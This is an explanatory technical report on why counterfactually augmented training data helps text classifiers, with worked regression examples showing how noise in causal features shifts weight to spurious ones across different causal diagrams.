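# Does noise in causal features explain why counterfactual data augmentation helps?

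## The gain to be explained and the ideas needed to explain it

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) is training data for a text classifier in which each example is paired with an edited copy. A person changes the text just enough to make a different label correct, for example by turning a harsh film review into a kind one while leaving the plot summary unchanged. The classifier trains on both versions. Researchers adopted the method because classifiers often do well on text like their training data but badly on other text, and models trained on CAD sometimes do better on text from new sources. The reason for this improvement is not settled. One explanation comes from the statistics of measurement error.

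### The word "horror"

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) introduced the method in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, using film reviews from IMDb. They trained linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word, and found "horror" among the strongest signs of a negative review and "romantic" among the strongest signs of a positive one. Calling a film a horror film names its genre without judging its quality. But reviews in the sample that contained "horror" were more often negative, so the word helped to predict the label.

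The edited copies undo this. An editor who has to make a negative horror review positive replaces the complaints with praise but keeps the word "horror", since the film is still a horror film. The word now occurs once with each label. When Kaushik and colleagues trained on originals and revisions together, "horror" and "romantic" stopped being predictive, as did stranger predictors such as "script", "minutes" and "lives".

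### How people made the edits

The editors were workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. After dropping the longest fifth of the reviews, Kaushik and colleagues drew 2,500, half positive and half negative, and gave each to two workers. They asked the workers to revise the text so that the opposite label fit, keep it coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. The ban on unnecessary changes breaks the link between genre and verdict. Without it, a worker could turn a bad review of a horror film into a good review of a romantic comedy, and the genre words would still correlate with the label.

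The researchers read every revision over four weeks. They rejected about 2 per cent, because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam, and randomly chose one accepted revision to keep for each original. No revision passed for 60 originals. That left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned $0.65 for it.

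Some of the edits swap one adjective for another. Others put scare quotes around "deep" and "realistic" to suggest sarcasm, raise a rating from 3 stars to 8, or add a bracketed remark that there is no reason to watch past ten minutes. Kaushik and colleagues also compared where two workers edited the same review. Of the places that either worker changed, both changed about 25 per cent. This share fell from 42 per cent in the shortest reviews to 16 per cent in the longest. Both workers had been told to change only what was necessary, yet they mostly changed different words, so there is usually more than one small way to reverse a review.

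The same study also covered natural language inference, a task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Workers revised only one sentence of each pair, and three other workers checked each new label.

### The gain at equal size

Adding a revised copy of every review doubles the training set, and more data usually helps, whatever it contains. A fair test therefore compares 1,707 originals plus their 1,707 revisions with about 3,400 originals. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison out of domain, meaning on data from a different source than the training data. The classifiers were trained on film reviews and tested on Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. They include a support vector machine (SVM) and naive Bayes, which are simple classifiers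 that work from word counts; a BiLSTM, which is a small neural network without pretraining; and BERT, a larger network that Google had already trained on a great deal of general text.

| Test data | Training data | SVM | Naive Bayes | BiLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | CAD (3.4k) | 79.3 | 78.6 | 71.4 | 83.3 |
| Amazon | Originals (3.4k) | 74.5 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| Twitter | CAD (3.4k) | 66.8 | 72.4 | 58.2 | 82.8 |
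| Twitter | Originals (3.4k) | 63.1 | 63.7 | 50.7 | 72.6 |
| Yelp | CAD (3.4k) | 85.6 | 86.3 | 73.7 | 86.6 |
| Yelp | Originals (3.4k) | 81.9 | 82.3 | 72.0 | 84.3 |

CAD does better in all twelve comparisons, by between 1.7 and 10.2 percentage points, but the direction of its effect is more consistent than the size. The researchers rebalanced the test sets for these figures so that half the labels were positive. On the unbalanced tweets of the 2019 study, CAD raised BERT's score by 3.6 points (from 79.3 to 82.9) rather than 10.2, and a model built on ELMo, an older pretrained network, did slightly worse on Amazon reviews with CAD than without it.

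Kaushik and colleagues found in 2019 that CAD slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews. The SVM reached 83.7 per cent with CAD and 85.1 per cent with the same number of original reviews; for BERT the figures were 88.5 and 90.2. A good explanation should cover this small loss as well as the gain elsewhere. If "horror" helps to predict the verdict on IMDb, a classifier that ignores the word should do a little worse there.

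These results date from 2020 and come from fewer than two thousand pairs and from models that are small by present standards. Later results are more mixed. *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the same human edits with RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT. Compared with standard fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 73.0 to 80.7 per cent on tweets but fell from 94.9 to 92.2 per cent on Yelp. Training-set size may account for part of those differences. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) matched the amount of data across methods and reports that training on CAD can still do worse out of domain than methods that don't use it. When the edits are machine-made, their quality matters too. In the experiments on multilingual topic classification in *Macro* (2026), one source of counterfactuals lowered accuracy on the ordinary test sets while another raised it.

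### Causal features, spurious features and interventions

A causal feature is a part of the input whose relation to the label stays the same across domains. For example, "awful" indicates a bad review of either a film or a toaster. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data through a common cause or through selection, and may stop doing so in a new domain. For example, "horror" presumably stops predicting the label when the reviews are of toasters instead of films. Joshi and He (2021) make the same distinction in a formal model in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, where they call the stable features "robust".

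A word's weight can differ between two domains without the word being spurious. Feder and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, point out that "boring" might count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance. They do not call it spurious, because being boring bears directly on the verdict in both cases. Whether a word is spurious also depends on how it predicts the label.

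Two things can be correlated because they share a cause. Hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and burglaries, so the two rise together although neither affects the other. Similarly, suppose that films with small budgets are more likely to be horror films and more likely to be bad because of their budgets. Genre and verdict will then be correlated in film reviews even if no reviewer holds the genre against the film. Selection can produce a similar correlation without a common cause, for instance if a website published only scathing reviews of horror films.

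A causal diagram represents such assumptions with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Here, arrows would run from the budget to the praise or complaint in the review, from that praise or complaint to the label, and from the budget to the word "horror". The diagram belongs to the causal setting because the text produces the label. In an anticausal setting, the arrow between text and label points the other way, from the reviewer's verdict to the words that express it.

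An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts its dependence on its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, where the gas level and the igniter normally determine the flame. If someone pours in kerosene and lights it with a match, the gas level and igniter no longer determine the flame, so one would erase the arrows leading into "flame" on the diagram. Similarly, when an editor is told to make a film review positive, the instruction fixes the praise regardless of the film's budget and the genre that budget led to.

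None of this shows whether a given model uses a given word. A spurious correlation in a dataset is only a reason to suspect that it does. A linear classifier's weight on "horror" shows directly whether it uses the word, but BERT has no such weight to inspect. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested models trained for natural language inference by making minimal edits that removed a suspect pattern and kept the correct label. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of a contradiction label by about ten in the data. Removing it did not reliably lower either BERT's or RoBERTa's predicted probability of contradiction.

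### Variance, covariance and least squares

The explanation is easiest to state for a regression. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, so reviews that all contain the same number of complaints have zero variance in complaints. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their distances from their means. It is positive when they tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Least-squares regression chooses the weights that make the average squared prediction error as small as possible. With a single feature x and a label y, the weight comes out as

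weight = Cov(x, y) / Var(x).

In an example with four reviews, two contain "horror" (x = 1) and are negative (y = −1). The other two lack the word (x = 0), and one is positive (y = +1) and the other negative. The covariance is −0.25 and the variance of x is 0.25, so the weight on "horror" is −1. Adding a revised copy of each review, with the same x and the opposite y, reduces the covariance to zero, so the weight is also zero.

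With two features, each weight also depends on how the features covary, which is why measurement noise matters. Measurement noise is the random difference between a feature's true value and the value the model receives. For example, a classifier that counts words of praise will score a sarcastic "brilliant" as a compliment.

### The explanation and what it has to survive

In 2020, Kaushik and colleagues proposed that noise in causal features explains the gain from counterfactual data augmentation. In their account, a model receives the causal features of a text with some error, and a spurious feature that shares a common cause with them carries some of the information obscured by that error. Training therefore puts weight on the spurious feature, which improves predictions in the original domain but worsens them where the feature's correlation with the label no longer holds. Edits that set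 the causal features from outside remove this correlation, so there is no longer a reason to put weight on the spurious feature.

They call the analysis speculative themselves, and it could fail in several places.

In the simplest linear version of the causal setting, the spurious feature gets zero weight if the causal feature is measured perfectly, so the edits would have nothing to repair. Kaushik and colleagues grant that the words of a review are not noisy in the way a thermometer reading is, but argue that the imperfect representations a network learns from limited data have much the same effect. This argument is an analogy and needs its own evidence.

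One reason to doubt that the edits change only the causal feature is the low agreement between editors. Another is that BERT got 77.3 per cent right when Kaushik and colleagues trained it to tell original reviews from revised ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so something besides sentiment makes the revisions recognisable. Qiu and colleagues also argue that training on CAD can make a model focus on the edited words at the expense of informative context that the editors left alone.

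Whether the spurious relation changes in a new domain depends on the test data, so it has to be checked for each one. A link between genre and sentiment that a model has learned from book reviews will probably not hold for reviews of kitchen appliances. It may well hold for audiobook reviews, as Kaushik and colleagues note, and in that case the explanation predicts little or no gain from removing it.

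Finally, edited copies might help on unfamiliar text simply because they add new wording to a small training set. Bae and colleagues tested a method that swaps, inserts and deletes words or replaces them with synonyms, without flipping any labels. It reached 81.2 per cent accuracy on tweets and 95.3 on Yelp, against 80.7 and 92.2 for human CAD. Human CAD did better on the revised film reviews (95.5 against 93.7), where one would most expect it to. Higher accuracy on tweets is thus weak evidence for the noise account until someone shows what flipping the labels adds beyond more varied wording.

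## Calculating how noise in the causal feature shifts weight to the spurious one

Kaushik and colleagues base their explanation on a model with only two features, which is small enough to solve by hand. In the film-review example, let x1 be the amount of praise in a review, which is the causal feature. Let x2 be the genre vocabulary, the spurious feature, on a scale where romantic words count upwards and horror words downwards. The label y is the verdict, here a number instead of a choice between positive and negative. The film's budget z is again the common cause of praise and genre, and the model consists of three equations:

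x1 = bz + u1

x2 = cz + u2

y = a·x1 + uy

The numbers a, b and c set how strongly each cause acts on its effect. The terms u1, u2 and uy are independent random influences. For example, u1 covers everything other than the budget that affects how much praise a film gets. The term uy is label noise, the randomness left in the verdict once the amount of praise is fixed. All variables have a mean of zero, so the formulas need no constant term. The equation for y does not include the genre, x2.

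### The weights with clean and with noisy measurement

Write V1 and V2 for the variances of the two features and C for their covariance. The features have only the budget in common, so C = bc·Var(z). The verdict is a·x1 plus independent noise, so its covariance is aV1 with the praise and aC with the genre. Least-squares regression on two features gives the weights

w1 = [V2·Cov(x1, y) − C·Cov(x2, y)] / S

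w2 = [V1·Cov(x2, y) − C·Cov(x1, y)] / S

where S = V1V2 − C². Each numerator starts from a feature's own covariance with the label and subtracts the part that runs through the other feature. With the covariances filled in, the first numerator is aV1V2 − aC², which equals aS, so w1 = a. The second is aV1C − aCV1, so w2 = 0. The regression recovers the true effect of praise and ignores genre, even though genre and verdict are correlated. (In the anticausal setting, genre can get some weight even with clean measurement.)

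Now suppose the model receives x1 + e instead of x1, where e is a random error with variance s that is independent of everything else. The variance of the first feature rises from V1 to V1 + s. None of the covariances change, because e is unrelated to genre and verdict. The two terms in the second numerator therefore no longer cancel: (V1 + s)·aC − C·aV1 leaves aCs. The denominator grows to S + sV2, and the weights become

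w1 = aS / (S + sV2)

w2 = abc·Var(z)·s / (S + sV2)

Genre now adds information that the noisy reading of the praise lacks: romantic vocabulary suggests a bigger budget, and so a better film.

The definition of the noisy feature as its true value plus independent error comes from the appendix of the paper by Kaushik and colleagues. Their main text gives the error a variance of Var(u1) + s, which would leave some error even at s = 0, but the weights they report match the appendix. They also describe w1 as proportional to 1/s, which holds only approximately and only when s is large. At s = 0 the weight is a, whereas a quantity proportional to 1/s would be infinite. The appendix gives the exact formula, w1 = a / (1 + λ), where λ = sV2/S is proportional to s.

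The second weight can also be written as

w2 = (a − w1)·C/V2

The first factor is the weight that x1 has lost. The second is the weight genre would get if we predicted praise from genre alone. The lost weight therefore shifts to the spurious feature at a rate that depends on how well that feature predicts the causal one, and none shifts if C is zero.

### A worked example

If a, b, c and the variances of z, u1, u2 and uy are all 1, then V1 = V2 = 2, C = 1 and S = 3, so w1 = 3/(3 + 2s) and w2 = s/(3 + 2s). The table also covers noise on the spurious feature.

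| Noise variance on x1 (s) | Noise variance on x2 | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| without limit | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

At s = 3, the two features have equal weights, although only praise affects the verdict. As the noise grows without limit, the weight on praise goes to zero and the regression relies on genre alone.

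When x1 is clean, noise on x2 makes no difference, because the variance of x2 does not appear in the numerator of w2, which stays at zero. When x1 is noisy, noise on x2 shifts some weight back to the causal feature. In the last row of the table, the weight on genre falls by more than half and the weight on praise rises from 0.60 to 0.64. However much noise one adds to x2, the weight on praise rises no further than 0.67, its value if genre were missing, because x1 is still noisy.

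If both features have the same amount of noise, the weight on genre rises at first, peaks in this example at about 0.13 when the noise variance is about 1.7, and then falls as the noise obscures genre too. The mechanism is therefore strongest when a model detects the causal feature badly and the spurious one well. That seems plausible for film reviews, where a single word can reveal the genre but the verdict may depend on sarcasm or on a comparison that runs over several sentences. A model that detects everything equally badly would probably rely less on genre.

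### The same problem in older statistics

With a single noisy feature, least squares gives the weight aV1/(V1 + s), which is closer to zero than a. Statisticians call this effect attenuation. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, credits Charles Spearman with showing in 1904 how to correct a correlation for it. The correction requires the measurement's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from the true value. In the worked example, the reliability of x1 is 2/(2 + s), or about 0.67 at s = 1.

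Attenuation causes a further problem when researchers control for the noisy variable. Kahneman (1965), in *Control of spurious association and the reliability of the controlled variable*, gave a formula for the partial correlation in this case, which Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre (2020) restate in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect*. A partial correlation is the correlation between two variables that remains after controlling for a third. If the two variables are related only through the third, perfect control reduces the correlation to zero, but imperfect control subtracts only the reliable fraction of the original correlation. In the film example, genre and verdict correlate at 0.41. Controlling for praise with a reliability of 0.67 subtracts two thirds of this, and the formula rescales the remainder to a partial correlation of 0.20.

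Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which go up on hot days. Over 120 simulated days, the two correlated at 0.49, and controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02. They then replaced the recorded temperature with people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40. The partial correlation was 0.33 and statistically significant. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found a spurious relationship in 92 per cent of the runs. Temperature here corresponds to praise, and ice-cream sales to genre.

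A larger sample makes this kind of mistake more likely because it gives a more precise estimate of w2, which is not zero. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a standard test with an intended false-positive rate of 5 per cent would find an effect of a variable that has none. With 300 observations, correlations of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.4, the rate was 19 per cent. With 30,000 observations it was 76 per cent, even though the correlations were half as strong. At a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, the rate for the larger sample was still 25 per cent.

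For counterfactually augmented data, this would explain why a model trained on twice as many original reviews still does worse than one trained on originals and revisions. In the worked example, extra originals bring the weight on genre closer to 0.20, which is the wrong value for a domain where genre is uninformative. But the analogy with classical measurement error depends on where the noise comes from. If it comes from learning on limited data, as Kaushik and colleagues suggest, more originals should also reduce the noise, and with it the weight on genre. More data doesn't reduce classical measurement error, so the analogy is weakest here.

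The same problem arises in economics. According to a widely used theory, a firm's investment should depend on the ratio of its market value to the replacement cost of its capital, and its cash flow should add nothing once that ratio is known. Economists running regressions keep finding that cash flow does add something. Abel (2018), in *Classical Measurement Error with Several Regressors*, attributes this to measurement error in the ratio combined with a positive correlation between the ratio and cash flow. Abel calls this mechanism "weight shifting". With the numbers from the film example, the general formula gives the same 0.60 and 0.20.

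Abel also shows that a feature can pick up weight without being correlated with the causal feature, as long as it is correlated with another spurious feature that is. Suppose the word "midnight" is common in romances but unrelated to how good a film is. Romantic vocabulary has a positive weight because it is correlated with quality. But some of that vocabulary has nothing to do with quality, and "midnight" helps to identify this part, so the regression gives "midnight" a negative weight as a correction. A text classifier uses thousands of words, so many such indirect effects are possible. A list of the words that correlate with the causal feature would miss them.

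Sorjonen and colleagues give an equation for the spurious weight expected from noise alone, using only the observed correlations and the reliability of the control variable. For the film example at s = 1, it gives 0.16 in standardised units, which matches the weight of 0.20 in the table. In principle, one could compare the expected weight with the weight a classifier puts on a spurious word to see whether noise is enough to explain it. But the reliability is hard to estimate. A psychologist can give the same questionnaire twice, but it's much less clear how to do the equivalent for a network's measure of praise. Sorjonen and colleagues also point out that the equation covers only one predictor and one control.

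### What the spurious weight costs in a new domain

A weight on genre is harmful only if it makes predictions worse. Kaushik and colleagues expect it to do so out of domain, but they calculate only the weights. The prediction errors below were calculated for this report, using their model and the values in the worked example.

At s = 1 the prediction is 0.6(x1 + e) + 0.2x2. The true verdict is x1 + uy, so the error is

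0.4x1 − 0.2x2 − 0.6e + uy

Let k be the covariance of praise and genre in the domain where one tests the model, and let everything else stay as it was in training. The average squared error is then 0.32 + 0.08 + 0.36 + 1 − 0.16k, or

mean squared error = 1.76 − 0.16k

The model that uses both features has an error of 1.60 in training, where k = 1. Its error rises to 1.76 in a domain where genre and praise are unrelated (k = 0) and to 1.92 where the relationship is reversed (k = −1). A model that uses only the noisy praise gives it a weight of 0.67 and has an error of 1.67 in every domain, because its error does not depend on k.

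| Noise variance on x1 (s) | Both features, k = 1 | Both features, k = 0 | Both features, k = −1 | Noisy x1 only, any k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.92 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.44 | 2.89 | 2.20 |
| without limit | 2.50 | 3.50 | 4.50 | 3.00 |

The pattern resembles the first results with counterfactually augmented data, where accuracy fell a little on the original kind of review and rose elsewhere. A model without genre has a slightly higher squared error on the original data (1.67 against 1.60) and a lower one where the link is gone (1.67 against 1.76). But any explanation in which the model stops using a cue that works only on the original data would predict this too. The sizes of the changes are also hard to compare, because the experiments report accuracy rather than squared error.

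The model with both features still has the lower error in some new domains. At s = 1, this happens whenever k is above about 0.58. For other noise levels, the break-even point is k = (5 + 2s)/(8 + 4s), which falls from 0.625 when there is very little noise to 0.5 when there is a great deal. So in this example, the correlation between genre and praise has to lose roughly 40 to 50 per cent of its strength before using genre increases the error.

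Adding noise to the spurious feature has an effect similar to leaving it out, but weaker. With noise of variance 2 on x2 in both training and testing, the error at s = 1 is 1.64 on the original domain and 1.70 at k = 0, compared with 1.60 and 1.76 without that noise. Kaushik and colleagues expect the same pattern of some loss on the original domain and a relative improvement elsewhere when they replace words that the editors left unchanged with random ones.

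These figures assume that genre words vary as much in the new domain as they did in training, which is doubtful for a word like "horror", since toaster reviews hardly ever contain it. If x2 stays at its training average in the new domain, the error at s = 1 is 1.68, almost the same as the 1.67 of the model without genre. If it stays at some other value m, the error rises by 0.04m², because every prediction is off by the same amount. A spurious word that disappears in the new domain therefore adds little error. The explanation works only if some spurious words stay common in the new domain but no longer go with praise or complaint. Possible examples are "will", "my" and "has", which Kaushik and colleagues list among the words with large weights in the classifiers trained on original reviews. These words are as common in toaster reviews as anywhere else.

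Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, simulate a closely related case. The outcome has two causes, only one of which is available to the models. A third variable, the stand-in, has no effect on the outcome but carries information about the missing cause, much as genre does when the noise on praise grows without limit. They trained one model on the available cause alone and another on both the available cause and the stand-in, then disturbed one variable at a time. The second model did better as long as the stand-in stayed linked to the missing cause, but did worse once they added enough noise to the stand-in. Shifting the average of the missing cause hurt both models but didn't make the stand-in useless. Zuo and Wang conclude that no fixed choice of features is best for every kind of change between domains.

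They offer this as one reason why models restricted to causal features so often fail to beat ordinary training on new domains, a result they cite from Nastl and Hardt (2024) among others. They also cite Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), who argue that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because their new domains leave the spurious correlations intact.

Checking whether a spurious correlation has weakened in a new domain may not require labels. The error e is independent of genre, so the covariance between the noisy praise and genre is k, which one can estimate from unlabelled text given some measure of each feature. Zuo and Wang use summaries of this kind, such as variances and correlations in the new domain, to decide when to drop a feature that stands in for a cause the model can't see. Their method improved predictions in simulations and in two applications, although the gain was small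 in one, which predicted income from census data. They also prove that the summaries can fail, because a change in the unseen cause and a change in its stand-in may look the same in unlabelled data but require opposite choices.

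## Choosing the causal diagram and the kind of noise that matters

So far, "noise" has mostly meant measurement noise. But the label is noisy too, since two reviews with the same amount of praise can be labeled differently, and so is the spurious feature, which may follow the label closely or loosely. The causal diagram determines which of these kinds of noise shifts weight to the spurious feature. Label noise has no effect on the weights in the diagram used so far, but it does in other diagrams.

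### When the reviewer's sentiment produces the words

Kaushik and colleagues also work out an anticausal version of their model, in which the reviewer first forms an opinion of the film and then writes the review. The budget z affects both the opinion y and the genre q. The opinion produces the praise x1, and the genre produces the genre vocabulary x2:

q = az + uq

y = bz + uy

x1 = dy + u1

x2 = cq + u2

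The constants again give the strengths of the effects, but the letters belong to different arrows than before. The term u1 now covers everything that affects how much praise a review contains, other than the opinion. For example, some people who love a film write only three dry sentences about it.

Let K be the covariance of genre vocabulary and opinion, which is abc·Var(z). The least-squares formula then gives genre the weight

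w2 = K·Var(u1) / S

where S = V1V2 − C², as before. In the causal setting, the two terms of the numerator cancelled. Here they leave a remainder, because some of the variation in praise has nothing to do with the opinion. Genre therefore gets weight even if the model reads the praise perfectly. Similarly, a doctor who infers an illness from a fever can do better by also asking where the patient has travelled, however accurate the thermometer is.

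Measurement noise in the praise adds its variance to Var(u1), so misreading a compliment has the same effect as a reviewer being reserved. The table shows the results when all constants and variances start at 1.

| Change to the example | Weight on praise | Weight on genre |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Measurement noise of variance 1 on praise | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Measurement noise of variance 1 on genre | 0.64 | 0.09 |
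| Unlimited noise on praise | 0 | 0.33 |
| Unlimited noise on genre | 0.67 | 0 |
| Variance of uy raised from 1 to 4 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

Here, unlike in the causal setting, noise on the genre shifts weight to the praise even if the model reads the praise perfectly.

The anticausal version also avoids the problem that errors from learning on limited data should shrink as the training set grows, which weakens the explanation. If sentiment produces the words, the noise includes differences in how reviewers express an opinion, and collecting more reviews doesn't remove those differences. A model trained on twice as many original reviews should therefore still put weight on genre.

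However, the best weight for the causal feature now varies between domains. In the example, a model that uses only praise gives it a weight of 0.67. In a domain where opinions vary more (Var(uy) = 4), the best weight would be 0.83, even though reviewers express their opinions in the same way. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) expect models to adapt to new domains more easily in causal tasks than in anticausal ones for this kind of reason, and find that about 30 published results on domain adaptation fit this expectation.

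### When the label produces the spurious feature

In both of these models, genre and verdict are related only through the budget. But a spurious feature can also be an effect of the label. Suppose a website prints "Readers also enjoyed" under every review with a high star rating, and this text ends up in the training data. The phrase then predicts the label very well on that website and not at all on others.

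Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse this case. Let m be the part of the label that the causal features determine. Then, in training,

y = m + label noise

x2 = y + spurious noise

and in the new domain x2 consists of the spurious noise alone. (They allow several features of each kind, which the single numbers m and x2 stand for here.)

A model can treat m and x2 as two imperfect readings of the label and average them, with a share α on m and 1 − α on x2. The label noise then contributes α² times its variance to the mean squared error, and the spurious noise contributes (1 − α)² times its variance. The error is smallest when

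α = spurious noise variance / (label noise variance + spurious noise variance)

No other pair of weights gives a lower training error. If the label noise has variance 4 and the noise in the spurious feature has variance 1, α is 0.2, so four fifths of the weight goes to the spurious feature. That reduces the mean squared error in training to 0.8, from 4, the lowest possible using m alone. In the new domain, if m has variance 10, the same weights give an error of 11.04, while a model that used only m would still have an error of 4.

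The model extends an example from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). In that example, the spurious noise has variance 1, and the label noise has variance 10 in one training set and 20 in the other. The best weight on the spurious feature is 0.91 in the first set and 0.95 in the second.

Arjovsky and colleagues also built an image version from handwritten digits. They labelled each image by whether its digit was below five, then flipped 25 per cent of the labels. They coloured each image red or green to match the resulting label, with errors in 20 per cent of one training set and 10 per cent of the other. Colour therefore predicted the label better than the digit did. A network trained in the ordinary way got 87.4 per cent right on the training sets but 17.1 per cent on a test set where they had reversed the link between colour and label. A network given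 the images in grey got about 73 per cent on both.

### Whether retraining the last layer helps

A network that puts most of its weight on a spurious feature may still have learned the causal one. Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2022 that refitting only the last layer was often enough to correct such a network. This layer combines the learned features into a prediction, and they refitted it on a small sample without the spurious correlation. Ye and colleagues ask when this works. They study a two-layer linear network that is trained on unlimited data from the first domain and then has its last layer refitted in the new domain.

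Their Theorem 1 covers the case where the label noise is smaller than the spurious noise. As training continues, the error after refitting comes to at most

1 + (label noise variance / spurious noise variance)

times the lowest possible error. With variances of 1 and 4, that is 1.25 times. The theorem assumes that the network's overall weights do not shrink to zero during training.

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case and gives a lower bound. The error after refitting is at least

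1 + ½ · (label noise variance / spurious noise variance) · r

times the lowest possible one, where r is at most 1 and depends on the variances of the causal features and on the weights the network has learned. With variances of 4 and 1, the bound is three times the lowest error if r is 1, but it may be much weaker if r is small.

A network with a single learned feature shows why refitting can fail. With label noise of variance 4 and spurious noise of variance 1, that feature is 0.2m + 0.8x2. Refitting can only multiply it by a constant. Multiplying by five restores m to its proper size but also gives x2, now pure noise, a weight of 4. If m has variance 10, the best constant leaves an error of about 10.2, when the lowest possible is 4. If the two noise variances are swapped, the feature is 0.8m + 0.2x2, and refitting reduces the error to 1.24, when the lowest possible is 1.

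Ye and colleagues tested this on Dominoes, a set of images with a car or truck in the top half and a handwritten 0 or 1 in the bottom half. The vehicle is the causal feature and the digit is the spurious one. They flipped 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 per cent of the vehicle labels and, separately, the same percentages of the digit labels, which made 25 combinations. For training, they paired vehicles and digits whose labels matched after the flips, and in the new domain they paired them at random. They ran each combination five times, starting from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and compared accuracy after refitting the last layer with and without the training on Dominoes.

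Training on Dominoes raised accuracy by 6.7 percentage points when the vehicle labels had less noise than the digit labels. As the noise on the vehicle labels rose or the noise on the digit labels fell, the gain shrank and then became a loss of up to 12 points. The direction of these changes fits the theory, but their sizes are hard to compare with the formula for α, because the formula uses variances and the experiment measured noise as the percentage of labels flipped.

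The same trend appeared in two sets of photographs, measured by accuracy on the group where the model did worst. In Waterbirds, where the background is misleading for 5 per cent of the training images, training raised this accuracy by 1.8 points with no label noise but lowered it by 5.5 points with 10 per cent label noise. It was already harmful at 6 per cent. In CelebA, where the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender, training still helped by 0.5 points at 10 per cent label noise, although the spurious noise was only 6 per cent. This result doesn't contradict the theorems, which compare the refitted network with the best possible one and don't cover the network before training.

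Their remedy is to fix some of the features without using the labels, so that noisy labels can't displace them, and to train the rest as usual. On Waterbirds with 10 per cent label noise, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 87.6 to 92.4 per cent. With clean labels, it did slightly worse than ordinary training (94.5 against 95.0 per cent).

These experiments used images and refitted the last layer on the new domain, whereas the first experiments with CAD used text and tested the models without refitting. The image experiments therefore support the claim that label noise can affect which features a network learns, but they don't test whether label noise explains the gain from CAD.

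### How the same noise acts in different diagrams

| Noise that increases | Praise produces label; genre shares a cause | Label produces praise; genre shares a cause | Label produces the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise on the causal feature | Weight shifts to spurious | Weight shifts to spurious | Weight shifts to spurious |
| Random part of the label | No change | Weight shifts to causal | Weight shifts to spurious |
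| Noise in the spurious feature | No change if the causal feature is clean; otherwise shifts to causal | Weight shifts to causal | Weight shifts to causal |

The diagrams differ most in the second row. In the causal setting with a common cause, the random part of the verdict is unrelated to both praise and genre, so it makes the predictions worse without changing the weights. If the label produces the spurious feature, that feature also reflects the random part. For example, when a reviewer gives five stars on a whim, "Readers also enjoyed" still appears under the review, even though nothing in the review's argument would have predicted the rating.

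In the anticausal setting of Kaushik and colleagues, uy is the part of the opinion that the budget does not explain, so it is not label noise in the strict sense. The reviewer expresses this part in the praise, along with the rest of the opinion. Raising the variance of uy therefore makes praise more informative and genre less so.

The effect of label noise thus depends on the arrow into the spurious feature. Ye and colleagues say their theorems also apply when both features are effects of the label, so the arrow between the label and the causal feature can point either way.

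Flipping labels at random in a finished dataset would therefore not test for the mechanism, because the text was there before the flips and can't reflect them. If the labels are +1 and −1 and a share f is flipped, every covariance between a feature and the label is multiplied by 1 − 2f. The least-squares weights are multiplied by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In Dominoes, Ye and colleagues flipped the labels first and attached the digits afterwards. In Waterbirds they couldn't change the backgrounds, so they chose which labels to flip in a way that kept the background misleading for 5 per cent of the images.

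All of this assumes unlimited data. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, show that in small samples, label noise can make a model more likely to rely on a spurious feature, even if the noise doesn't affect that feature. They consider models with many more parameters than training examples, which can memorise any example that their features get wrong. Suppose a spurious cue gives the right answer for 900 of 1,000 reviews and the causal features give it for all of them. A model that relies on the cue must memorise 100 exceptions, and one that relies on the causal features none. If a quarter of the labels are then flipped at random, the first model must memorise about 300 reviews and the second 250. This halves the advantage of the causal features, so the model may learn to rely on the cue if it is simpler to learn.

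BERT also has many more parameters than the few thousand reviews it was trained on, so label noise could matter for it under any of the diagrams. But Qiao and Low found no clear benefit on real benchmarks from methods that resist label noise, and they suspect the problem is milder in practice than in their theory.

### Deciding which diagram fits a task

The causal direction between text and label depends on how people collected the data. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, propose a test for images. If editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation, the image causes the annotation. A doctor who calls a mole "suspicious" from a picture might have described an edited picture differently, but editing the picture would not have changed a biopsy result. For text, Jin and colleagues ask whether the text or the label existed first, and whether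 someone produced the second from the first.

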